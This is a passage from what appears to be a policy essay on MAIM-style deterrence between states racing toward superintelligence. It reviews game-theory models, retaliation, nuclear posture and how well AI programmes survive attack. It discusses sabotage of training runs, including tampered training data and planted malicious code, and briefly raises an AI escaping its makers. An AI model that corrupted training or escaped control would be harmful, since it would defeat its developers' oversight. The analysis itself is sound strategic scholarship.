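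The outcome then depends on whether the expected gain from speeding up alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16. If c is 10, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up whatever the other does, although both would be better off going slowly. If c is 30, a country that expects its rival to go slowly will do the same, so restraint can last once both countries are going slowly.

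A larger catastrophe does restrain these countries, which seems to contradict Tan, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the RAND game, a country whose rival has already sped up will suffer c whether or not it speeds up too, so c cancels out of its decision and it speeds up. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. In both models, fear of disaster restrains a country only while it believes its rival is holding back.

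Abraham and colleagues also extend the game over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries can then keep each other to the slower pace by threatening to speed up permanently if the other cheats. This works best when AGI still seems distant and the slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country must also be able to notice cheating.

Neither model allows sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes it and finds that in a single round the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.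 Root's result is consistent with MAIM's claim that sabotage will happen by default, but it counts against the hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough to keep the peace.

### Two Moonshots

In all of these models, governments know what the prize is worth. RAND has also watched people try to judge its worth. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an American president. In the first turn, they received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

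The participants had to judge whether either claim was believable, and they argued about what China would gain by arriving first. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. The size of the advantage they expected also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but unsettle relations with China in a crisis. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

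The exercise suggests that advisers would argue hurriedly over the value of V, which the models treat as a given number. But six runs with people playing American officials cannot show what a real president would do, let alone how China would respond.

### Misreading a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China could each misjudge how close the other is to superintelligence. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design that needs few chips and fail to act in time.

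Arnold mainly objects that chips, computing power and datacentres are easy to count but are only part of what drives progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories. A spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival cannot tell which the spy intended.

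Arnold describes a spiral in which each side reasons, "If my rival thinks I am close, it will attack, so I had better attack first." The burglar example follows the same logic, but Arnold argues that governments won't know the real probabilities and will rely on something like Schelling's imperfect warning systems.

The analysts' job would be hard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one suspicious project in fifty is an intelligence recursion, and that analysts identify 90 percent of recursions but also raise the alarm over 5 percent of harmless projects. Only about 27 percent of their alarms would be correct. If a frightened government told them to miss almost nothing, they might catch 99 percent of recursions but raise the alarm over 20 percent of harmless projects. Then only about 9 percent of alarms would be correct, and the rival would suffer many more unprovoked attacks.

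A false alarm over AI would usually do less harm than one over missiles. A mistaken act of sabotage may set the victim's work back a few months, whereas a government cannot recall nuclear weapons it launches by mistake. Sabotage is still dangerous because of how the victim might respond, and because governments take more chances with weapons that seem low-risk.

### A hair trigger, and who is to blame for it

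Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr thought MAIM would make these dangers much worse. In a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they predicted that each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened governments towards early attacks with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM's escalation ladder, talks and inspections would make this less likely.

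The fear comes from the prospect that one country will gain total dominance. Mazarr's best answer is that such a moment is unlikely, because superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single step that lets one country disarm the rest. If so, countries have less need to be ready to strike at short notice, but also less need for MAIM.

Their reply works better for some parts of MAIM than for others. Inspections and talks would make false alarms rarer, and they resemble Schelling's advice to improve an enemy's warning system. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states not to harden their projects against sabotage. That keeps an early attack effective, and a government that expects one has less time to check whether an alarm is false. Even if the race creates the fear, a state that follows this advice chooses to remain an easy target for a frightened rival.

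## Can a state whose AI programme was sabotaged strike back?

A state that leaves its AI projects easy to attack could still try to protect them by threatening to retaliate. But MAIM depends on rivals being willing to sabotage one another, and a victim able to punish them severely might deter them.

### What a second strike needs

For a second strike to deter, some of the victim's forces must survive the attack, the victim must know who attacked, an order to retaliate must reach the surviving forces, and those forces must do more harm than the attacker can bear. Wohlstetter did not include identifying the attacker in his list of conditions, presumably because in 1958 the United States had only one enemy with nuclear bombers.

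A developer whose AI project is sabotaged may not realise it was attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs have unpredictable results even when the software has no bugs, which makes many cyberattacks hard to detect. If a saboteur tampers with the training data, the only visible sign may be a model that performs worse than expected.

The order to retaliate would also come slowly. Private companies own America's frontier AI, so a company would first have to notice the damage and report it, which might alarm its investors. Intelligence agencies would then have to identify the culprit confidently enough to persuade a president that a ruined computation justified a hostile act. If, to use invented numbers, the company detects and reports sabotage 80 percent of the time, the agencies then identify the saboteur half the time, and the president then retaliates half the time,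 the saboteur faces a 20 percent chance of punishment. If it gains 100 units from wrecking the project, the punishment must do it more than 500 units of harm to deter it.

### What the victim could use

The obvious response is to sabotage the attacker's AI project in return, which the victim's hackers would probably still be able to do. But Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that damaging the attacker's AI sector would be punishment enough. A state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own project in order to stop the leader's. If stopping the leader is worth 100 to that state and its own project is worth 20, it gains 80 even when retaliation is certain. A saboteur with hardly any AI industry has even less to lose.

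Retaliation in kind also does little to undermine MAIM. It leaves both projects damaged and delays superintelligence, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues want. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI, whoever builds it, might even accept the loss of its own project.

The victim could instead retaliate with AI systems it has already deployed. Sabotaging a training run does not affect finished models, which a military might use to find flaws in the attacker's software or direct drones. These models would make retaliation faster and larger, but the harm they would do is uncertain. A warhead's effects follow from physics, whereas a cyberweapon may stop working as soon as the other side repairs the flaw it exploits. The attacker may also have defensive AI of similar quality. In their critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind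 the United States.

Deployed AI has another weakness as a second-strike weapon because it may become obsolete while the victim decides whether to use it. A nuclear-armed submarine can wait at sea for weeks without becoming less dangerous. But if the saboteur's project continues and produces a superintelligence, the saboteur may be able to block retaliation altogether. Tan assumes in his model of the race that whoever comes second ends up with almost nothing. A victim that believed this would have to retaliate before the saboteur finished, perhaps without good evidence of who the saboteur was.

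The victim could do more harm by using conventional or cyber attacks against something other than AI, such as a port or a naval base. Mueller thinks a state relying on punishment would probably need to threaten such retaliation, because an attacker using malware or missiles against AI risks few of its own troops and so has little to lose in the attack itself. The United States already pays for armed forces able to fight China, so it would not need to build new ones.

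Threats to retaliate for sabotage can be hard to believe. An attacker may doubt that its victim would bomb a port over a failed training run, since that could start a war. A government can try to remove the doubt by announcing exactly what will trigger retaliation, but Mueller warns that an opponent can then safely do anything short of that. He adds that American and Russian leaders have often declined to carry out such threats over the past decade. Retaliation is easier to believe when it also protects the victim. If a government finds the servers a saboteur is using, for example, it has every reason to disable them, whatever it promised beforehand.

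Nuclear weapons can survive, reach their targets and do unbearable harm, so they meet every physical requirement of a second strike. Sabotaging an AI project would not affect them, though a finished superintelligence might. But few people would believe a threat to use them over a failed training run. Mueller considers it certain that subtle or limited attacks below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though even the victim may not know in advance where the threshold lies.

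Mueller observes, however, that no state could bombard American AI facilities with missiles anonymously, and that crippling the whole industry would take more than a few strikes with low casualties. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter the most violent maiming attacks while having almost no effect on covert ones.

Mueller is somewhat reassured that attacks small enough to hide will probably also have limited effects. But he notes that an attack that takes few resources may be worth trying even when it will probably fail. Suppose an attempt uses 1 unit of resources, succeeds 5 percent of the time and gains 100 units when it does. The saboteur then gains 4 units on average, and a 20 percent chance of a punishment that takes away 10 units would still leave an average gain of 2.

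### Seven conditions for MAD

Wildeford and Delaney tested MAIM against seven conditions that, in their view, make nuclear retaliation reliable enough to deter. They found that MAIM lacks four of them and were uncertain about the other three.

| Condition for MAD | Verdict on MAIM | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing | AI may improve gradually, with no step as unmistakable as a nuclear launch |
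| A visible attack | Missing | Developers may hide or disperse their work, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| An identifiable attacker | Missing | An AI could imitate another country's methods or attack with no clear operator |
| Retaliatory forces that survive | Uncertain | Nobody knows what advanced AI attacks will look like or whether they will defeat existing defences |
| Retaliation that succeeds | Uncertain | Maiming attacks may fail, and developers can rebuild or move |
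| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain | An advanced AI may escape its makers, whereas a warhead cannot launch itself |
| Mutual understanding | Missing | Governments do not yet operate by MAIM's rules |

The comparison is not fully consistent, because "attack" changes meaning. When Wildeford and Delaney discuss red lines and visibility, the counterpart of a nuclear attack is a rival's progress towards superintelligence. When they discuss identifying the attacker, the counterpart is somebody's use of AI as a weapon. When they ask whether retaliation would succeed, they mean the maiming attack itself.

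If the rival's AI project counts as the attack, the attacker is fairly easy to identify, because a large datacentre can be located and traced to its owner. The forces that would respond also survive, at least until the project is nearly finished. On this reading, MAIM does better than the table suggests, though its red line is still unclear. If the sabotage counts as the attack, a missile strike would be about as visible as a nuclear one and nearly as easy to trace, while malware would be neither visible nor easy to trace.

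An AI project is less suitable than a missile to hold in reserve because its owner could lose control of it. But that danger also gives rivals, and even allies, a reason to stop the project that they would not have if its owner could keep it safely under control.

A commenter on the essay, writing as one of the people behind the proposal, said the essay overstates the obstacles to MAIM but conceded that nuclear weapons produce a much more stable mutual vulnerability. The commenter also suggested that stealing a rival's model could count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The victim would still have its model, and might find it even harder to say what punishment the theft deserved.

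### When retaliation protects the racer

Under MAD, the threat of a second strike prevents a nuclear attack, while under MAIM, sabotage is supposed to prevent a bid for superintelligence. If the state making that bid can threaten painful retaliation, its rivals may leave the project alone, so the ability that made nuclear rivals cautious would help the state complete its bid.

The effect is like using a city's residents as a shield. If fear of retaliation cut the chance of successful sabotage from 96 to 48 percent, the value of racing would rise from −1 to 47, with the same invented prize and cost.

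Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could exploit this. It could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, strengthen its AI projects and conceal their progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

Whether the threat would work depends on what the rival expects to happen if it does nothing. A government convinced that it is about to lose its independence may accept having a few ports bombed in order to keep it, but might not accept nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders could prefer risking American domination, which might never come, to risking a nuclear exchange.

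Hendrycks and Khoja regard MAIM as pre-emption, so they reject testing it for a second strike. In their view, a state disables a rival's project because it sees an imminent threat, and it doesn't need to have been attacked first. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer who doesn't know who would carry it out. They also observe that MAD has lasted even though reality has often strained its assumptions.

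Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence by denial can work without attribution. A developer that expects sabotage to ruin its project will stop investing in it, even if it can't identify the saboteur. But they also want early acts of sabotage to serve as warnings, and for that the developer has to know who was responsible. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will repair the fault and carry on, without learning that a rival objected. If the rival admits responsibility, the developer will understand the warning, but its government will also know whom to punish. The rival could perhaps admit responsibility privately and deny it publicly, which would make it easier for the victim's government not to retaliate.

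The same tension affects the value of being better able to identify attackers. Mueller, who wants to discourage attacks on AI, regards this ability as plainly desirable. Under MAIM, it would protect innocent countries from mistaken retaliation, but it would also make rivals more reluctant to carry out the sabotage that is supposed to restrain a state that is racing ahead.

Mazarr, by contrast, argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD by relying on readiness to strike first. Both superpowers experimented with first-strike weapons and doctrines, but he credits the nuclear peace to the fact that neither could strike first without facing retaliation. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He also wants the United States to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to attack its AI and go unpunished.

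This account of the Cold War is more accurate than the comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which suggests that nations came to accept that a bold attempt at dominance might draw a pre-emptive strike. Whether the inversion is a fault depends on which act counts as the attack. If it is the sabotage, MAIM requires states to give up the protection that kept them safe from nuclear attack. If it is the bid for dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, sabotage is closer to a second strike, because it responds to a hostile act and the responding state must still be able to carry it out.

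Governments do not yet see AI research in that way. Wildeford and Delaney note that training an AI is currently considered a normal and legitimate activity, while firing missiles at a datacentre is considered unacceptable. As long as most people share this view, a victim of sabotage will feel entitled to retaliate, and its allies will probably support it. Mazarr's remedy depends on superintelligence arriving too gradually for anyone to gain total dominance. If he is wrong, guaranteed retaliation would protect the leading project until its owner gained that dominance.

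### When a maiming attack might meet a nuclear response

American policy leaves open the possibility of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the first Trump administration wrote that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and on American or allied nuclear forces and their control and warning systems. The declaration did not mention cyberattacks, but many readers assumed it covered them.

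When a reporter asked at the launch of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, John Rood, the Pentagon's policy chief, would neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear response to a cyberattack, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018). He said that the context would matter a great deal and that some ambiguity was good for deterrence. If an attack was strategic and substantially affected American infrastructure and people, he said, the government would weigh its response, "perhaps to include nuclear weapons".

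Officials at the briefing presented this as a clarification of long-standing policy. An analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, called the added wording unprecedented because it so greatly changed what counts as an extreme circumstance.

The Biden administration used more cautious language in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* quotes the administration's position that nuclear weapons must also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The administration set what it called a very high bar for using them. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, citing the damage that adversaries could do by non-nuclear means.

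No formal posture review has followed. The Arms Control Association reported that in August 2026 Elbridge Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands America's strategic nuclear forces, confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same. Colby also said that a large nuclear strike might have consequences "way out of proportion" to the dispute or, more plausibly, that political leaders would refuse to order one. He was arguing for smaller nuclear options, but his point applies especially to a dispute over a datacentre. If the Pentagon acquires those smaller options, a nuclear response to a serious maiming attack may become somewhat more credible.

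Sabotaging a training run would almost certainly fall below any nuclear threshold, since it kills nobody and leaves public services running. A cyberattack on a power plant is more dangerous if the plant also supplies a city, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review lists attacks on civilian infrastructure among those that could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. An attack on a military datacentre could be worse still if the datacentre helped to process missile warnings or transmit nuclear orders. The United States might interpret its loss as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the attacker was targeting only the AI research at the same site.

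The seriousness of a missile strike on a commercial datacentre is harder to judge. The building might be empty, but the attack would be on American soil, and the United States could not be certain while the missile was in flight that its warhead was conventional. Wildeford and Delaney think such a strike would probably carry a greater risk of escalation than a cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite American ambiguity in defence of imprecise red lines, observing that no rival has tested it by bringing down the US power grid. But if the threat of nuclear retaliation is what restrains those rivals, it would also discourage them from attacking power plants, which is a step on MAIM's escalation ladder.

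Cyberattacks and other covert sabotage avoid most of the danger of nuclear retaliation, but only while they work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence and cooperation over a race, warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to such sabotage, a MAIM-style threat would have to rely on missiles alone. Better protection against malware could therefore leave a frightened government to choose between letting the project finish and launching a missile strike, the kind of attack most likely to bring a nuclear reply.

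## How much of an AI programme would survive an attack, and whether more should

Survivability is an AI programme's ability to keep working after an attack, and reconstitution means rebuilding what the attack destroyed. Together they determine how much delay sabotage can cause. An AI programme needs chips, electricity, algorithms, skilled staff and model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Chips and electrical equipment are bulky and slow to replace. Weights and algorithms are information, so a developer can copy them before an attack.

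| | Concentration in 2026 | Copying and hiding | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few companies own most of them, and one Taiwanese firm makes nearly all the most advanced | Nobody can copy them quickly, and large clusters are hard to hide | Months if suppliers have stock, years if factories are lost |
| Power | A large site relies on a few connections or generators | Spare equipment is expensive and visible | Days for a simple repair, often years for a large transformer |
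| Model weights | The developer decides how many copies to keep | Very easy | Hours from a backup, months without one |
| Algorithms | Many people know most of them | Easy to copy and almost impossible to destroy | Little to replace while code and staff survive |
| Staff | A small number of specialists, mostly in a handful of cities | People can move but nobody can copy them | Years to train, less to recruit from other laboratories |

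In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney calls computing "very centralized" and relatively easy to sabotage. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both can be right, because a country's AI industry occupies many sites while a single frontier training run usually occupies one or a few. A saboteur who wants to stop one project therefore has few targets, but has more if the government is willing to reassign chips from banks and film studios to the damaged project.

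Ownership is concentrated too. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says overlapping American regulations slow construction and narrow the market, which creates single points of failure for the whole country. Electrical and optical parts are another bottleneck. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that a shortage of copper, transformer steel or photonic components would slow both commercial datacentres and the Pentagon's networks, because they use the same power and server equipment.

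Weights are the easiest part of an AI programme to protect from destruction, because the developer can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. But extra copies make the weights easier to steal, because the developer has to guard every one.

### Saved training states and partial damage

A missile that hit a datacentre would therefore destroy machines but probably not the knowledge of how to use them. Abecassis argued similarly that a developer hit by software sabotage can return to an earlier saved state. How much work it loses depends on how soon it notices the sabotage. Suppose a training run is due to last 100 days, the developer saves its state every night, and a saboteur corrupts it on day 60. The developer would have to repeat six days of work if it noticed at the end of day 65, or 41 days if it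 noticed only when the run ended.

The developer must also know which saved state is clean. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust the model for military work. A backup does not help against a false claim, because the model was never compromised.

Destroying some of the chips would cause less delay than one might expect. If an attack on day 60 of the same run destroyed half the chips, the remaining 40 days of work would take 80. If it destroyed 11 percent, the share of centrifuges that Abecassis thinks Stuxnet affected, the work would take 45 days. The attack would add a whole year only if it destroyed about 90 percent of the chips and the developer could not replace any of them. The delay could be longer, because the chips depend on shared cooling and networks, and damage to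 those could idle chips that the attack did not hit.

Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60 percent chance that it then acts, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI by that much. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still doubt that it will cause a long delay.

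### Spreading a training run across several sites

Some developers already train models in more than one place. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several datacentres in 2023, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could work on the same job.

Distance is a problem because the chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step. *DiLoCo* (2023), by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to reduce this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. In small experiments, the method worked as well as ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. A year later, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents, but that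 model was far smaller than the leading models of the time.

Spreading a training run across several sites makes it more likely to survive an attack only if the project has capacity to spare. Suppose a saboteur attacks every site and has an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each one (the numbers are invented). A project at a single site has a 20 percent chance of surviving. If it has five sites and any one of them could finish the job slowly, its chance rises to 67 percent. But if the job needs at least three of the five, the chance falls to about 6 percent, which is worse than keeping everything in one place. Developers who link sites because no single location can supply enough electricity are closer to this last case, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to leave capacity spare.

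### Wartime damage in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon's datacentres in 2026 show how unevenly machines and information recover. In early March, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company's account of structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

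On 15 September, about six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore resources or data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS said it was replacing the equipment, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that the company gave no completion date. Iran had also attacked the Bahrain site again, and in July it claimed to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

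These were ordinary cloud services, which are much easier to move than a frontier training run. A company can rent space for its website in another country within hours. A developer that lost several hundred thousand chips would need another cluster of similar size. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, pointed out after the September announcement that computing capacity is already scarce. The developer would probably keep its weights but still lose many months.

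### How long past attacks delayed weapons programmes

Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the raid had mixed effects. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without firmly deciding to build one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret weapons programme. Its scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor, and they worked inefficiently. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

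Stuxnet delayed Iran for a much shorter time. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran took about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant out of service, which matches the 11 percent that Abecassis cites. It replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

Israel and the United States did far more damage in June 2025, when twelve days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Estimates of the delay varied widely. The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) reports that the Pentagon estimated one to two years, though its spokesman gave no evidence. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which the agency had low confidence, had put the delay at months, while Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years". Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike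 Iran's Nuclear Program* also cites unnamed officials who said the enriched uranium had survived. A stockpile of uranium resembles a saved training state, because it preserves years of work and its owner can move it.

The bombing also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the agency had also lost track of the uranium stockpile. A state that sabotages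 a rival's AI project could also end up knowing less about the rival's research, since the victim will expel inspectors, look for spies and move what remains.

One attack is seldom enough. Suppose an attacker strikes f times a year and sets the project back by s years each time. The project then advances by 1 − fs years each year. A six-month setback once a year halves the pace, so a three-year project takes six years. Stopping the project requires fs to be at least 1, for example a one-year setback every year. The attacker will find it hard to keep this up if the victim responds as Iraq did, by continuing in secret. A frontier AI project is harder to hide than a small enrichment laboratory, because it uses as much electricity as a city and releases that energy as heat. But the Iraqi and Iranian cases suggest that a maiming attack will be most effective the first time.

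Hendrycks and colleagues could accept much of this, since they hope only to delay superintelligence by some years. Halving a rival's pace would do that, provided the rival did not respond by committing to a goal it had not yet chosen.

### The cost of going underground

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not protect a large AI project from missiles at a reasonable cost. They say no current defence can protect an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles, so the state would have to bury it. That could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years, and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and expanding it later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively hard. Insiders and hackers could still damage the finished project, and rivals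 would have years to sabotage the construction.

The argument from cost has weakened since it was made in March 2025. Haranas reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure. Several hundred billion dollars is still an enormous sum, but a superpower that believed its survival was at stake could pay it.

Time is a more serious obstacle. If an ordinary datacentre takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten, so a government that expected superintelligence within five years could not finish one in time. It might still choose lighter protection, since a building that only has to withstand drones needs much less rock above it. The UAE is considering underground datacentres after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware.

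Hendrycks and colleagues make a strong case against burying one giant site, but there are cheaper ways for a programme to survive an attack. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and a spare datacentre can serve paying customers until the developer needs it.

### What the ABM Treaty protected

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fortification is impractical. They also want states to agree not to attempt it, because even a rumour that a rival was fortifying its datacentres could cause alarm. They compare such an agreement to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. The treaty banned nationwide missile defences but let each country defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one of these sites. The United States withdrew from the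 treaty in 2002.

Both governments had come to fear that defences would prolong the arms race, as McNamara had warned Johnson, and make a first strike more attractive.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a flawed precedent for keeping AI projects vulnerable, because it kept cities exposed while letting the United States and the Soviet Union protect their weapons. Both countries went on hardening their silos and sending missile submarines to sea. The treaty also allowed each to defend a missile field, since missiles that could survive an attack made a first strike less tempting. If an AI project is more like a weapon than a city, the nuclear precedent suggests that rivals should welcome each other's projects becoming harder to destroy.

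Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that each side needs to keep the power to stop the other from winning total dominance. A fortified datacentre would take away a rival's power to sabotage, just as a missile defence would have taken away the Soviet Union's power to retaliate. This answer is reasonable if a bid for superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. But governments would have to leave valuable buildings exposed to everyone, including enemies with no interest in superintelligence. Iran attacked Amazon over its support for the American military, and an agreement between the United States and China would not have prevented that.

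An agreement not to fortify AI programmes would also be harder to check than the ABM Treaty was. Missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build and could be photographed by satellites, and each country promised in the treaty not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites could probably also detect the digging for a huge underground datacentre, but they could not detect extra backups, better software or stricter background checks on staff.

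### Should supporters of MAIM oppose strong cybersecurity?

Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue "cybersecurity level 5". This is the highest of five security levels described in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. A developer at that level could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Delaney reasons that weaker security would let rivals see what a project was doing and sabotage it with software, making them less likely to resort to missiles.

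Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous model weights away from terrorists, so they cannot want weak security in general. A developer might in principle aim for security that stops criminals but lets a determined government through. This would be hard to maintain, because criminals can buy or steal tools that governments developed, and a foreign agency that breaks in to corrupt a training run can also copy the weights.

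Some American advisers are instead urging developers to protect their programmes better. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that defence and intelligence agencies help to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and test them in a government facility. Delaney himself notes that anyone who prefers an American race over MAIM should harden datacentres early, invest in distributed training and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage.

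### Resilient Equilibrium, AGI Rideout and Mueller's three approaches

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The United States would also collect as much intelligence as possible about Chinese AI and about accidents and misuse, and would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt by dispersing, concealing and hardening facilities, keeping spare capacity, and preparing to run essential services when some systems have failed.

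Two parts of this plan conflict. Mazarr hopes each country will feel safer because it knows what the other is doing, but he also recommends hiding parts of the AI industry. If China followed the same advice, the United States would know less about Chinese AI.

Frelinger and Mueller named their strategy AGI Rideout. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster during the transition to artificial general intelligence, whichever country gets there first, and keep as many options open as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that a rival's AI produced.

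Resilience is useful even if nobody attacks. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries which cope well with AI accidents could eventually overtake those that developed advanced AI first. But Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium offer less protection against a rival that loses control of its AI. Spare American datacentres would not stop a runaway Chinese system, and a Chinese network designed to keep running after an attack might be harder for anyone to shut down.

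In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains why policies like these are hard to combine. He sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI into three approaches, which he calls protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

Protection includes active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. It works whatever the rival is thinking, because the defences are already in place, but the state has to pay for them in advance. Even extensive protection may gain it little, since an attacker can strike whatever remains exposed. Mueller also counts pre-emption as protection, because a state can protect itself by destroying the rival's means of attack, though this could start a major war.

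Threats of retaliation may be cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces, if its rivals believe the threats. Reassurance makes a rival more content to leave an AI project alone. A state could offer it by sharing technology, opening its research to inspection or deliberately leaving its AI projects vulnerable. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate.

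Mueller concludes that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". Sharing technology involves a similar trade-off, because it may reassure a rival while making that rival better at attacking. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, since several private companies own it and many of its parts duplicate one another.

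He finds resilience attractive because most of it adds little offensive power. A spare datacentre does not threaten anyone the way a new missile does. But the datacentre may still frighten a rival that relies on sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance.

### A country disperses its computing

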